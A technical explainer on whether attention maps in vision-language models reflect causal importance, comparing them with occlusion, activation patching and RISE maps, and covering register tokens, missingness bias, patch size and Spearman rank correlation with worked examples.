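This result is weaker evidence about patches than it may appear. InstructBLIP first compresses the image with a module called a Q-Former, so its image tokens do not correspond to squares of the grid. Relevancy also differs from raw attention because it tracks each token's influence through all the layers. Fazli and colleagues preferred this approach because they considered the weights of individual layers unreliable. A token with high relevancy on a black canvas may well affect the output, whereas blocking the sinks in LLaVA made little difference.

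### Background patches that describe the whole image

Image encoders also have outliers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a Meta encoder trained on unlabelled images. Most of its patch vectors were shorter than 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150, and these outliers were roughly ten times as long as the rest. They appeared on patches that looked almost identical to their neighbours, often in plain background areas. Only the three largest DINOv2 models had them, and only after about a third of training.

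Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to recover various facts from a single patch vector.

| What the linear model predicts from one vector | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Category of the image (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

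The high-norm vectors had lost much of the information about their own patches and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder learns to recognize redundant patches and reuses their tokens as storage. When they retrained the encoders with a few extra tokens, which they called registers, the high-norm vectors disappeared from the patches.

Suppose a VLM attends to a token of this kind in an empty corner of a photograph of an aircraft. The attention may be useful, because the token contains information about the aircraft. But hiding the corner with a neutral fill only replaces one plain square with another. The encoder can probably store the same information there or in another plain patch, so the answer margin barely changes. High attention and low occlusion importance are both correct here, because the model read the token but didn't need the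 pixels under it.

These encoder outliers and the language model's attention sinks are not simply the same tokens. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) passed visual tokens through a VLM's language model in isolation and examined the words they produced. High-norm tokens from the encoder produced words for the main object, such as "cat" or "person", far more often than other tokens did. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model largely made little use of these encoder outliers and had its own sinks, which were almost the same across images, with a similarity above 0.95 before the first layer. It remains unclear from these findings how often high attention weights fall on encoder outliers, and this probably varies between models.

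Cleaning up an attention map by deleting every token with an unusual vector is risky, because some of those tokens describe the main object. A length threshold would also miss some artifact tokens, since *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) found that they can have short vectors too. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead traces high-norm tokens to particular neurons and edits their activity, which removes the outliers without retraining the encoder. Darcet and colleagues studied DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so their results do not show whether SigLIP, the encoder in MedGemma, has such outliers.

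### A token covers more than its own square

Ordinary visual tokens also contain information from elsewhere in the image. The encoder is itself a transformer, and its patches attend to one another in every layer. Hiding one square therefore changes the vectors at other positions as well. For small changes, the effect on the answer margin is approximately

$$\Delta m_k \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\cdot \Delta x_i^{(k)},$$

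where $x_i$ is the vector of visual token $i$ and $\Delta x_i^{(k)}$ is how much it changes when the investigator hides square $k$. The sum runs over every visual token. An attention map gives square $k$ a score based on token $k$ alone, and part of that score reflects information from other squares.

The results from DINOv2 give some idea of how much mixing occurs. A linear model could correctly predict the category of the whole image from one randomly chosen ordinary patch vector 65.8% of the time, which would be impossible for most patches if the vector described only its own square. Ordinary vectors also retained good information about their position, with an average distance between the predicted and true positions of 0.79, compared with 5.09 for high-norm vectors. So the mixing adds information from the rest of the image without removing the local content. Jain and Wallace suspected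 the same kind of mixing in their recurrent text models.

Kim and colleagues saw signs of this when they measured the contribution of each visual token in LLaVA. Most of the important tokens lay on the main object, but they were only a sparse subset of its tokens, and a few background tokens also mattered. Kim and colleagues suggested, without settling the question, that the encoder may have stored information about the whole image in those background tokens, or that the language model may use them as anchors for storing information.

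Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, asked more directly whether the tokens that drive a model's output lie on the object in question. They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and used a method called causal tracing:

1. They ran CLIP on the original image with a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt" and recorded the matching score, $s_1$.
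2. They added noise to the image and recorded the lower score, $s_2$.
3. They ran the noisy image again, but restored the original vector of one token in one layer, and recorded the score $s_3$.

The causal contribution of token $t$ in layer $l$ is the share of the lost score that comes back:

$$\Gamma_{l,t} = \frac{s_3 - s_2}{s_1 - s_2}.$$

They then correlated $\Gamma$ with the overlap between the token's square and a box around the target. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Over 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. It was similarly low in larger VLMs, both with noise of the kind used in diffusion models and with blur:

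| Model | Correlation with noise | Correlation with blur |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 |

These values compare causal contribution with the location of an object. The calculation does not use attention weights, so the values can't confirm the similar ones that Sadanandan and Behzadan found for attention and occlusion. They are relevant instead to the assumption that the tokens important to a model must lie on the object a person would point to.

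Even for that purpose, IoU is a flawed measure of overlap. A square that lies entirely inside the target box has an IoU equal to its own area divided by the area of the box, so it scores low whenever the target is large. Kumar S and colleagues cite a token with a high causal contribution, 0.718, and an IoU of only 0.049, but a square fully inside a box about 20 times its size would have the same IoU. The token may therefore be on the target, not beside it. Other highly ranked tokens had no overlap at all, which is better evidence that important tokens can lie outside the target.

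Mixing also poorly explains the differences between layers. Tokens in early layers have had little chance to exchange information, so if mixing were the main cause, the correlation should start high and fall. In CLIP it was low throughout and rose slightly in the later layers. Noisy estimates, useful context around the target and the IoU measure could all contribute to the low values. Kumar S and colleagues call the evidence from larger VLMs preliminary.

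### Routes through the question words

An attention map usually shows how much one text token attends to the image, but that token may get most of its visual information through other tokens. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) traced the routes that information takes in four LLaVA models by blocking them one at a time. They used six kinds of question about photographs, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and analysed only questions that the model answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked attention between two groups of tokens across a nine-layer window around that layer, then measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

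In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, they found the following:

- Blocking the last token from attending to the image had little effect. Only one of the six kinds of question showed a slight drop.
- Blocking the last token from attending to the question words lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers.
- Blocking the question words from attending to the image lowered it by about 60% on average in layers 0 to 4. A second drop, around layer 10, averaged about 21% on four of the six kinds of question.

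Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches that contained the relevant objects from the rest. The other patches accounted for most of the drop in the earliest layers, and the object patches for most of the drop around layer 10. General information about the image seems to reach the question words first, followed by details about the object, and the combined information then seems to pass from the question words to the last token. By about the middle of the network, the model's internal state at the last token already indicated the correct answer.

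An attention map read from the last token, as in Kadir and Sonntag's experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, would miss almost all of the bed patch's effect on the answer, because that effect passes through the word "bed" several layers earlier. The map shows only the last token's direct attention to the patches, a route that the LLaVA models barely needed.

Information may still take the direct route even though blocking it has a small effect, because the last token could still attend to the image in the 31 layers outside the window. Kim and colleagues also found that the label of the assistant's turn receives image information along with the last token, so when only the last token is blocked, image information can still reach it through the label.

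Kim and colleagues' finding that no significant image information reached the question words conflicts more seriously with Zhang and colleagues' account. Differences between models can't explain the conflict, because Zhang and colleagues report similar results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in which Kim and colleagues made their main measurements. But the tasks differ. Kim and colleagues asked only for the main object in the photograph, so the question named nothing that the model could look up in the image.

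The studies also blocked image information differently. Zhang and colleagues removed the image connections, while Kim and colleagues replaced the image information with averages from other images because they were concerned that removing it puts the model in a state it never normally encounters. Part of the 60% drop in the earliest layers could be damage from removal. But Kim and colleagues tested the text tokens after cutting the less important heads off from the image, and most of the heads they kept were in the middle and later layers, so they would have had difficulty detecting image information that reached the question words early on. Which route dominates probably depends on the question, so an attention map read from one fixed token may agree with occlusion for some questions and not for others.

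### Replacing attention with noise

A patch's effect on the answer depends on both attention and the feed-forward networks that process each token's vector separately between attention steps, but attention weights don't reflect what the feed-forward networks do. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, compared the two kinds of step in 15 VLMs. One of their measures tracks how much a step adds new directions to the model's vectors or changes how many directions they use. It runs from 0 to 2 and averaged 0.21 for feed-forward networks and 0.06 for attention, which is about as small as the change from adding information about token positions. A second measure, of how much a step mixes information between tokens, rose by 0.61 in attention and by 0.02 in feed-forward networks. Attention mostly rearranges existing information, and feed-forward networks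 turn it into something new.

Xi and colleagues then tested how much the precise weights matter. In selected heads and layers of the language model, they replaced the attention scores with a pattern unrelated to the question, using the same pattern in all of them. They tried random Gaussian noise, the image encoder's attention, and a measure of the edges and contrast in each patch. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly across seven benchmarks. With noise, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 86.54% to 87.51% on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, and fell from 63.3% to 62.9% on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning with images.

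This does not mean that a VLM can do without attention. Xi and colleagues ranked the heads in each layer by how much attention they gave to text, and replaced only a middle band, 30% of the heads in two of the models below and 60% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the two LLaVA models, they also changed only six or seven of the later layers. Accuracy on VMC-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, shows how much depends on the choice of heads:

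| Model | Unmodified | Noise in the chosen heads | Noise in all heads of the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.34 | 74.76 | 70.98 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.71 | 50.70 | 47.05 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.79 | 67.80 | 30.14 |

The choice of layers matters too. When Xi and colleagues moved the replacement in LLaVA-1.5-7B from layers 18 to 23 to layers 2 to 13, accuracy fell to 30.52%. This fits the large effects Zhang and colleagues found when they cut image connections in early layers of the same model family. Xi and colleagues chose the heads and layers by comparing settings on VMC-Bench, so the small gains on that benchmark may partly reflect the selection. This concern applies less to the results on the other six benchmarks.

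Where the experiment made a head's attention weights random without lowering accuracy, that head's ranking of the patches is poor evidence of what the answer depended on. An attention map averaged over all heads still includes such rankings. But the experiment cannot show that the unmodified model ignores those weights, because other heads may compensate for their loss. Kim and colleagues suspected this when blocking single heads had little effect.

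Xi and colleagues' results also suggest that attention carries some information about whether an answer is right. Inside the language model, they linked two patches whenever the attention weight from one to the other was at least 0.1. In 100 correctly answered questions from POPE, 13.1% of the links involved the object in the question, compared with 4.2% in 100 wrongly answered ones. Liu and colleagues found high attention to the evidence whether the answer was right or wrong, but they measured attention from text to patches, so both results can hold. The difference in links is a correlation, and object size could explain some of it, since a small object covers fewer patches and is also easier to miss.

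Benchmark accuracy is also a coarser measure than the margin shifts in an occlusion map. If noise in a head lowers the answer margin from 2.0 to 0.5, the model still gives the same answer, so its accuracy does not change. The head could affect the margin and the occlusion ranking of patches a good deal, yet appear dispensable in Xi and colleagues' test.

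## Measuring causal importance by hiding patches

Occlusion accounts for processing steps that attention weights leave out, but its result depends on which patches the investigator hides, what replaces them, and whether the rest of the image contains the same evidence. A problem with either map can produce a correlation near zero, so the occlusion map needs as much checking as the attention map.

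### The procedure

For a yes/no question and a 16 × 16 grid, an investigator makes the causal map as follows:

1. Run the model on the full image and the question. Note which answer has the higher score, and record the answer margin, $m_{\text{orig}}$.
2. Replace the pixels of one patch with a fill, such as uniform grey.
3. Run the model again with the same question and record $m_{\text{occluded}}$, the margin for the original answer, even if the model now prefers the other one.
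4. Store the margin shift, $\delta = m_{\text{orig}} - m_{\text{occluded}}$, in the patch's cell.
5. Restore the patch and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next one, until all 256 cells have a value.

This takes 257 runs, counting the first. The model doesn't need to write out its answer, because the scores for the first word are enough. Step 3 matters when hiding a patch changes the answer. If the model first answers "yes" by a margin of 1.0 and then "no" by 0.5, the margin for "yes" falls from 1.0 to −0.5, a shift of 1.5. Measuring the second margin in favour of "no" would give a shift of only 0.5.

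Some shifts are negative because the patch was evidence against the answer. For example, if the model's answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" is "yes", hiding a patch that shows part of the heart's edge in its normal place may raise the margin. A shift could also be negative because the fill happens to look like evidence for "yes".

A signed map ranks patches from the strongest support to the strongest opposition, with patches that have no effect in between. An absolute map ranks patches by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, so those with no effect are at the bottom. Suppose four patches, listed from most to least attended, have shifts of −1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1. Attention matches the absolute ranking perfectly, but its Spearman correlation with the signed ranking is −0.2.

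Sadanandan and Behzadan used the signed map for their main results and the absolute map to compare different kinds of heatmap. The absolute map seems a fairer comparison for attention, because attention weights have no sign and a model has to process a patch even to use it as evidence against an answer. But the absolute map also counts measurement error as importance. A patch with no real effect and a measured shift of −0.05 ranks above one with a real effect of 0.02.

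### Evidence in more than one place

Suppose two patches each contain enough evidence for the answer, with strengths $a$ and $b$. The model uses the stronger one, so the margin is $\max(a, b)$. If both strengths are 3, hiding either patch alone leaves the margin at 3, so both shifts are zero. Hiding both lowers the margin to 0. The causal map would show both patches as unimportant, although the answer depends entirely on the pair.

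If two patches have strengths 3 and 2, hiding the stronger one lowers the margin by 1 and hiding the weaker one does nothing. The shift measures how much better a patch is than its best substitute, not how much evidence it contains. An attention head might well give both patches large weights, and the attention and occlusion maps would then disagree without either being wrong.

Hiding a patch tests whether it is necessary given the rest of the image. Showing it alone tests whether it is sufficient:

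$$\text{necessity}_i = m(\text{all}) - m(\text{all except } i), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_i = m(\text{only } i) - m(\text{none}).$$

How far the two differ depends on how the model combines the evidence. With two patches of strength 3:

| Margin | Fall when one patch is hidden | Fall when both are hidden | Rise when one patch is shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$: either is enough | 0 | 3 | 3 |
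| $a+b$: the evidence adds up | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| $\min(a,b)$: both are needed | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A question such as "Are the two cups the same colour?" resembles the last row, because each cup is necessary but neither is sufficient. The two tests agree only in the middle row, where parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this independence as the assumption behind erasure tests. *AnswerMap* instead scores regions shown alone.

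Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared the two tests in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, using image classifiers, which choose a category instead of producing text. They scored each position by hiding a 3 × 3 block of patches around it, or by showing only that block on a blank image. To judge the rankings, they hid the top-ranked parts of the image step by step and averaged the category's score across the steps. A lower average is better because it means the ranking put the important parts first.

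On CLIP-L/14, a vision transformer, the ranking made by showing blocks alone did better than the one made by hiding them, with an average of 43.9 against 60.4. Showing alone also did better on the three other large vision transformers in this comparison. The evaluation itself consists of hiding things, but hiding one block at a time reveals little about what happens when its substitutes are gone too. Izadi and colleagues give redundancy as a reason that deletion underestimates importance. The order was reversed on four convolutional networks, an older type of vision model. On ResNet-50, for example, the averages were 14.7 for hiding and 15.7 for showing alone.

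Hiding several patches at once would expose redundancy, but a 16 × 16 grid has 32,640 pairs, and testing pairs would still miss evidence spread over ten patches.

### Choosing a fill

An investigator can delete a word and leave a shorter sentence, but they have to replace a deleted square of an image with something, because the model requires a value for every pixel. Common replacements are black, grey, the average colour of the dataset, random noise and a blurred copy of the original, all of which still give the model some visual input.

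Hiding patches can badly distort a model's predictions, a problem that Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, they blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the results. The network classified a picture of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. When they blacked out a random half of every image in a large test set, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as maze and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares.

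They repeated the experiment with a small vision transformer, but dropped the tokens of the missing squares instead of painting them black. The transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) attributes the difference to how the two types of network process an image. A convolutional network slides filters across a continuous grid of pixels and cannot skip a region, while a transformer processes a set of tokens and can run with some of them removed.

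The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours. LIME hides random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the results. For ResNet-50, the most important regions under one colour agreed with those under another barely more than random rankings would. Using the dataset's average colour or random colours did not remove the bias. Blurring reduced it, but a blurred region still leaks information, and a person could roughly recognise even fully blurred photographs. Training the network on images with half the patches missing largely solved the problem, but the explanations then describe a different network from the original.

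Most VLMs use a transformer as their image encoder, which should reduce the bias that hiding patches introduces. But occlusion studies of VLMs usually paint over pixels and keep all the tokens. Jain and colleagues also tested this on their transformer and found much less bias than in the convolutional network, but more than when they dropped the tokens.

Hiding irrelevant patches can change a vision transformer's prediction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. In one example, it correctly classified the full scan as "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they put black patches over irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Hiding patches generally shifted its predictions towards "healthy", even when they avoided covering the central patches where a tumour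 was most likely to be.

Chest X-rays carry a similar risk, because a grey square over a dark lung could look like an opacity, a pale area that may indicate disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked for this in CheXagent, a VLM for chest X-rays. On one dataset, covering the region that radiologists marked lowered the margin by 0.568 more than covering a random region of the same size. With blur instead of grey, the difference was 0.692, so the appearance of the grey square cannot explain the effect.

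Hiding a single patch is unlikely to cause the most dramatic failures. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias is closely tied to the fraction of the image that is missing, and one patch in 256 is only 0.4%. But the shifts from hiding single patches may also be tiny, in which case a small bias is enough to reorder them.

Bias from the fill affects a rank correlation mainly when it differs between patches. If the fill adds 0.2 to every shift, the signed ranking stays the same, but the absolute ranking can change. For example, true shifts of 0.3 and −0.4 become 0.5 and −0.2, so the two patches swap ranks by absolute value. In practice, the bias probably varies, because a grey square is conspicuous on a black background and almost invisible in grey tissue.

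Remedies include filling the hole with realistic content from a generative model, retraining the model on images with missing parts, and changing its architecture. All three take considerable work, and the generative model may add evidence of its own. Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its output scores $z$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

They choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected answers on masked images match the model's answers on the originals. On the brain scans, this improved the importance rankings of LIME and the related method SHAP. The correction may help less with a causal map made by hiding one patch at a time. If it treats the "yes" and "no" scores alike, it scales and shifts all 256 margins equally, so the signed ranking does not change.

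### Choosing a patch size

A nodule 10 pixels wide covers about 3% of a 56 × 56 pixel patch, so the margin shift from hiding that patch also reflects whatever else was in it. Sadanandan and Behzadan note that their grid may partly mask findings smaller than a patch. If the nodule lies on the border between two patches, hiding either one leaves half of it visible, and both shifts may be small. Patches of 28 × 28 pixels would locate the nodule better, but the map would take 1,025 runs instead of 257.

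An enlarged heart might cover 40 patches. Hiding one leaves most of the outline in place, so the model can still estimate the heart's size. All 40 shifts may be close to zero, even if hiding the whole heart would change the model's answer. Smaller patches make this worse. Larger patches help, and a 4 × 4 grid needs only 17 runs, but its squares cover lungs, ribs and other nearby structures along with the heart.

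Hiding overlapping blocks is a possible compromise. Covering a 3 × 3 block centred on each patch, as Izadi and colleagues did with their classifiers, removes up to 3.5% of the image per run and still gives a map of 256 scores. However, neighbouring scores become more alike because their blocks overlap. The best size depends on the finding, so no single grid suits a study with questions about both nodules and hearts.

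### Answers that hardly depend on the image

A causal map is also flat when the model relies mostly on the question. LLaVA-RAD, a chest X-ray model that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. If no patch affects the answer, the 256 patches are ranked by tiny differences that mean little, and the ranking's correlation with attention is not useful evidence about either map.

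*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun et al., 2026) examined how much seven open VLMs depend on visual input, mainly using 300 questions from POPE, the object-presence benchmark. Randomly removing 75% of the visual tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. However, the encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens could still describe the missing parts. Lan and colleagues also found that tokens from different regions became increasingly similar in the encoder's later layers, which is another form of redundancy.

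They then blacked out part or all of each image. The models scored 94 to 98% on the original images, 85 to 89% with the top half black, 76 to 81% with three quarters black, and 50 to 57% with the whole image black, which is about what guessing would give. So the models did use the image, but they seemed to need surprisingly little of it.

Overall accuracy understates the loss. About half of the questions were about objects that were not in the image, and a model that sees nothing can get all of these right by answering "no". In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", blacking out three quarters of the image lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 96% to 95% for absent objects and from 92% to 61% for present ones.

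For a closer comparison with occlusion, Lan and colleagues altered only the object in the question. They blacked out its exact shape, blacked out a box around it, or used an image-editing model to replace it with something else. These are the percentages of "yes" answers for objects that were present in the original photographs:

| Model | Original | Shape black | Box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
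| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

The high figures for a black shape are weaker evidence than the result for replaced objects. A black silhouette of a baseball glove still has the outline of a glove. A black box removes the outline, but "yes" may still be a reasonable guess if the rest of the photograph shows a baseball game. When the object is replaced, it is visibly gone and the right answer is "no", but LLaVA still said "yes" for 63% of these images.

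The answer margins changed much more than the answers. On the 149 questions about objects that were present, the average margin was 4.56 for the original image, 2.20 with the shape blacked out, 1.14 with the box blacked out and −0.14 without an image. Blacking out the box removed almost three quarters of the margin that the image had added, but in 12% of cases it did not lower the margin at all. These interventions cover a whole object, and hiding a single patch of a 16 × 16 grid would usually have a smaller effect.

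Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, also studied single regions. For each question, an object detector located the relevant part of the image, a second model traced its shape, and Zhang blurred it. If the detector found nothing, the blur covered the whole image. The Visual Sensitivity Index then measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed:

$$\text{VSI} = \text{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big).$$

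Here $x$ is the image, $x_\sigma$ the blurred version, $q$ the question, and $f$ the model's probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if the index is below 0.05. Across six VLMs and three sets of questions, 40% to 97% of samples were insensitive. The share was usually highest on a benchmark with many charts and diagrams, where blurring one region is less informative.

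A comparison on 200 samples with Qwen3-VL-8B shows how much the size of the change matters:

| Change to the image | Median index | Samples below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant region blurred | 0.09 | 41.5% |
| Patches covered | 0.09 | 42.0% |
| Whole image blurred | 2.78 | 6.0% |

Blurring the whole image nearly always affected the output, so the model did not completely ignore the image in most of the insensitive samples. The rest of the image could often make up for a blurred region, or the blur left enough of that region visible.

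An insensitive sample need not have a flat causal map either. If the probability of "yes" falls from 99% to 93%, with the rest on "no" in both cases, the index is 0.042 and the sample counts as insensitive. But the answer margin has fallen by 2.0, which would be a large shift in a causal map. The index is a poor measure of changes in the margin when the model is confident, so neither measure should be used as a substitute for the other.

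Zhang argues that the visual information reaches the encoder but not the answer. On 83 insensitive samples, a linear classifier using only the features of each model's own encoder could tell blurred from clean images with 72 to 79% accuracy, but the most likely next token changed in only 2 to 11% of the samples. The classifier's accuracy shows that the encoders register the blur, but not that they capture the evidence it obscures. Zhang also selected these samples because Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed, so few token changes were to be expected, at least in that model.

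Samples that were insensitive for one model tended to be insensitive for others. The average Spearman correlation between two models' indices was 0.40, and 0.55 on POPE. Whether a region matters therefore depends partly on the question and the image, and a study's choice of questions can make its causal maps flatter or sharper. The strength of the blur mattered less, and when Zhang varied it, the sample rankings had an average correlation of 0.89.

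### Hiding many patches at random

*RISE* (2018), short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, estimates importance by hiding many parts of the image at once. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the steps. The method starts with a coarse grid, switches each cell off with a fixed probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and moves it by a small random amount. It multiplies the image by this mask, runs the model and records the score. After many masks, the importance of pixel $i$ is

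$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot M)\, M_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]},$$

where $M$ is the mask, $M_i$ is its value at the pixel, and $f(x \odot M)$ is the model's score for the masked image. If every mask value is either 0 or 1, this is simply the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

RISE can detect evidence that ordinary occlusion misses. Suppose each patch is visible half of the time, and consider the two patches that are each enough for a score of 3. When either one is visible, the score is always 3. When an irrelevant patch is visible, the score is 3 only if at least one of the two informative patches is visible too, which happens three times out of four, so the average is 2.25. RISE therefore scores each informative patch 0.75 higher than the irrelevant one, whereas hiding them one at a time gave shifts of zero.

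The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. With $k$ patches that are each sufficient, it is $3/2^k$, which is only 0.003 for ten patches. Random variation between masks would easily hide a difference that small. Masks with larger cells can help when the copies are next to each other, because the copies then disappear together.

The method assumes that the model gives meaningful scores for images with large parts missing, which is where missingness bias is most severe. It also needs many runs, typically 4,000 to 8,000 for one map according to *AnswerMap*. Sadanandan and Behzadan got nearly uniform maps from RISE on their medical VLMs, even with up to 1,500 masks, because the models barely responded to random masking. A uniform map may reflect heavy redundancy or little use of the image, and RISE alone can't be used to determine which.

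### Moving activations instead of pixels

Causal Attribution via Activation Patching, or CAAP, leaves the pixels of the original image alone and changes the vectors inside the model. Izadi and colleagues developed it for vision transformers that classify images. These models have a special classification token, which collects information from the patches and from which the model reads the category. CAAP works as follows:

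1. Run the model on the original image and on a blank one, and save the vectors of every token in every layer.
2. Choose a patch and its eight neighbours.
3. In the run on the blank image, replace the vectors at these nine positions with those from the original image, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through the network.
4. Let the classification token read from this mixture, continue to the last layer, and record the score for the category.
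5. Repeat for every patch.

The score measures how much evidence the patch's vectors carry when they are surrounded by blank ones, so CAAP tests sufficiency. Unlike a patch of pixels on a blank background, these vectors already contain information from the rest of the original image. Kumar S and colleagues' causal tracing uses the same idea, restoring original vectors in a run on a damaged image.

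Izadi and colleagues stop at two thirds because attention between patches of the same object, relative to attention to other patches, peaked around the middle layers. In later layers, the vectors increasingly described the whole scene. Replacing a single token instead of nine gave worse results on all four large transformers they tested, apparently because one token carries too little evidence to stand out. The colour of the blank image made little difference.

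The method is also fast, because one additional run gives the scores for all patches. It does this by using a separate classification token for each patch and restricting what each token can attend to.

In the deletion test on CLIP-L/14, where lower is better, hiding parts of the image in the order given by CAAP led to an average score of 34.4, compared with 43.9 for showing pixels alone, 52.6 for RISE and 60.4 for hiding pixels. But when Izadi and colleagues revealed parts of a blurred image in order of importance, where higher is better, hiding pixels did as well as CAAP on DINOv2, with averages of 80.2 and 80.1. Hiding pixels was also slightly better than CAAP in the deletion test on ResNet-50.

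CAAP assumes that a vector plays the same role in later layers when its surroundings are blank. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unlike anything the model normally processes, but they saw no harm in practice. CAAP also assumes that the vector at a position describes that part of the image. The background tokens that Darcet and colleagues found violate this assumption, so CAAP could give a high score to a plain patch whose pixels hardly matter.

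In that respect, CAAP is closer than occlusion to what an attention map shows, since CAAP and attention maps both start from tokens inside the model. CAAP might therefore agree better with attention in a VLM, but Izadi and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left the extension to multimodal models open.

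## Computing and reading the rank correlation

The two maps give each of the 256 patches an attention score and a margin shift. These are in different units, so an investigator ranks the patches by each one and compares the rankings instead of the raw values. Spearman's ρ is a single number that measures how closely the two rankings agree.

### The formula and a small example

The patch with the highest score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Let $R_i$ be the rank of patch $i$ by attention and $S_i$ its rank by margin shift. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to the ranks instead of the scores:

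$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

If there are no ties, both lists contain exactly the numbers 1 to $n$, and only the differences $d_i = R_i - S_i$ can vary. The formula then simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

When the two rankings are identical, every difference is zero and ρ is 1. When one ranking reverses the other, the sum of squared differences reaches its maximum, $n(n^2-1)/3$, and ρ is −1. A sum of half that maximum gives a ρ of 0.

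Here is an invented example with nine patches:

| Patch | Attention | Attention rank | Margin shift | Shift rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | −0.01 | 9 | 64 |
| B | 0.20 | 2 | 2.10 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.12 | 3 | 0.03 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.08 | 5 | 0.00 | 8 | 9 |
| F | 0.07 | 6 | 0.06 | 2 | 16 |
| G | 0.06 | 7 | 0.01 | 7 | 0 |
| H | 0.04 | 8 | 0.04 | 4 | 16 |
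| I | 0.03 | 9 | 0.02 | 6 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 120, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 120)/(9 × 80) = 0. Yet B, the only patch that matters to the answer, ranks second in attention, so someone looking at the heatmap would find it almost immediately.

More than half of the 120 comes from patch A, which behaves like an attention sink, receiving a lot of attention but contributing almost nothing to the output. Leaving A out and reranking the other eight patches raises ρ to 0.43.

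Patches with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. If the example used absolute shifts, A and G would tie at 0.01, each would get rank 7.5, and ρ would be 0.12. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, the short formula needs a correction when there are ties, but Pearson's correlation of the ranks remains valid. Ties can be common in occlusion maps. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which scores between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. If a model computes its scores in this format, many small margin shifts come out as exactly zero.

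### What sinks can do on a full grid

Patch A did so much damage because it was one of only nine. Suppose instead that there are $n$ patches, that the $k$ most attended ones come last by margin shift, and that the two rankings otherwise agree perfectly. Each of the $k$ patches moves down by $n-k$ places and each of the others moves up by $k$, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6k(n-k)}{n^2-1}.$$

If attention and occlusion order 256 patches identically, except for sinks that rank at the top by attention and at the bottom by occlusion, one sink lowers ρ to 0.977. Ten sinks lower it to 0.77, and 25 lower it to 0.47. It takes 54 sinks, about a fifth of the image, to bring ρ down to zero. A few sinks therefore can't explain a near-zero value if the maps otherwise agree well.

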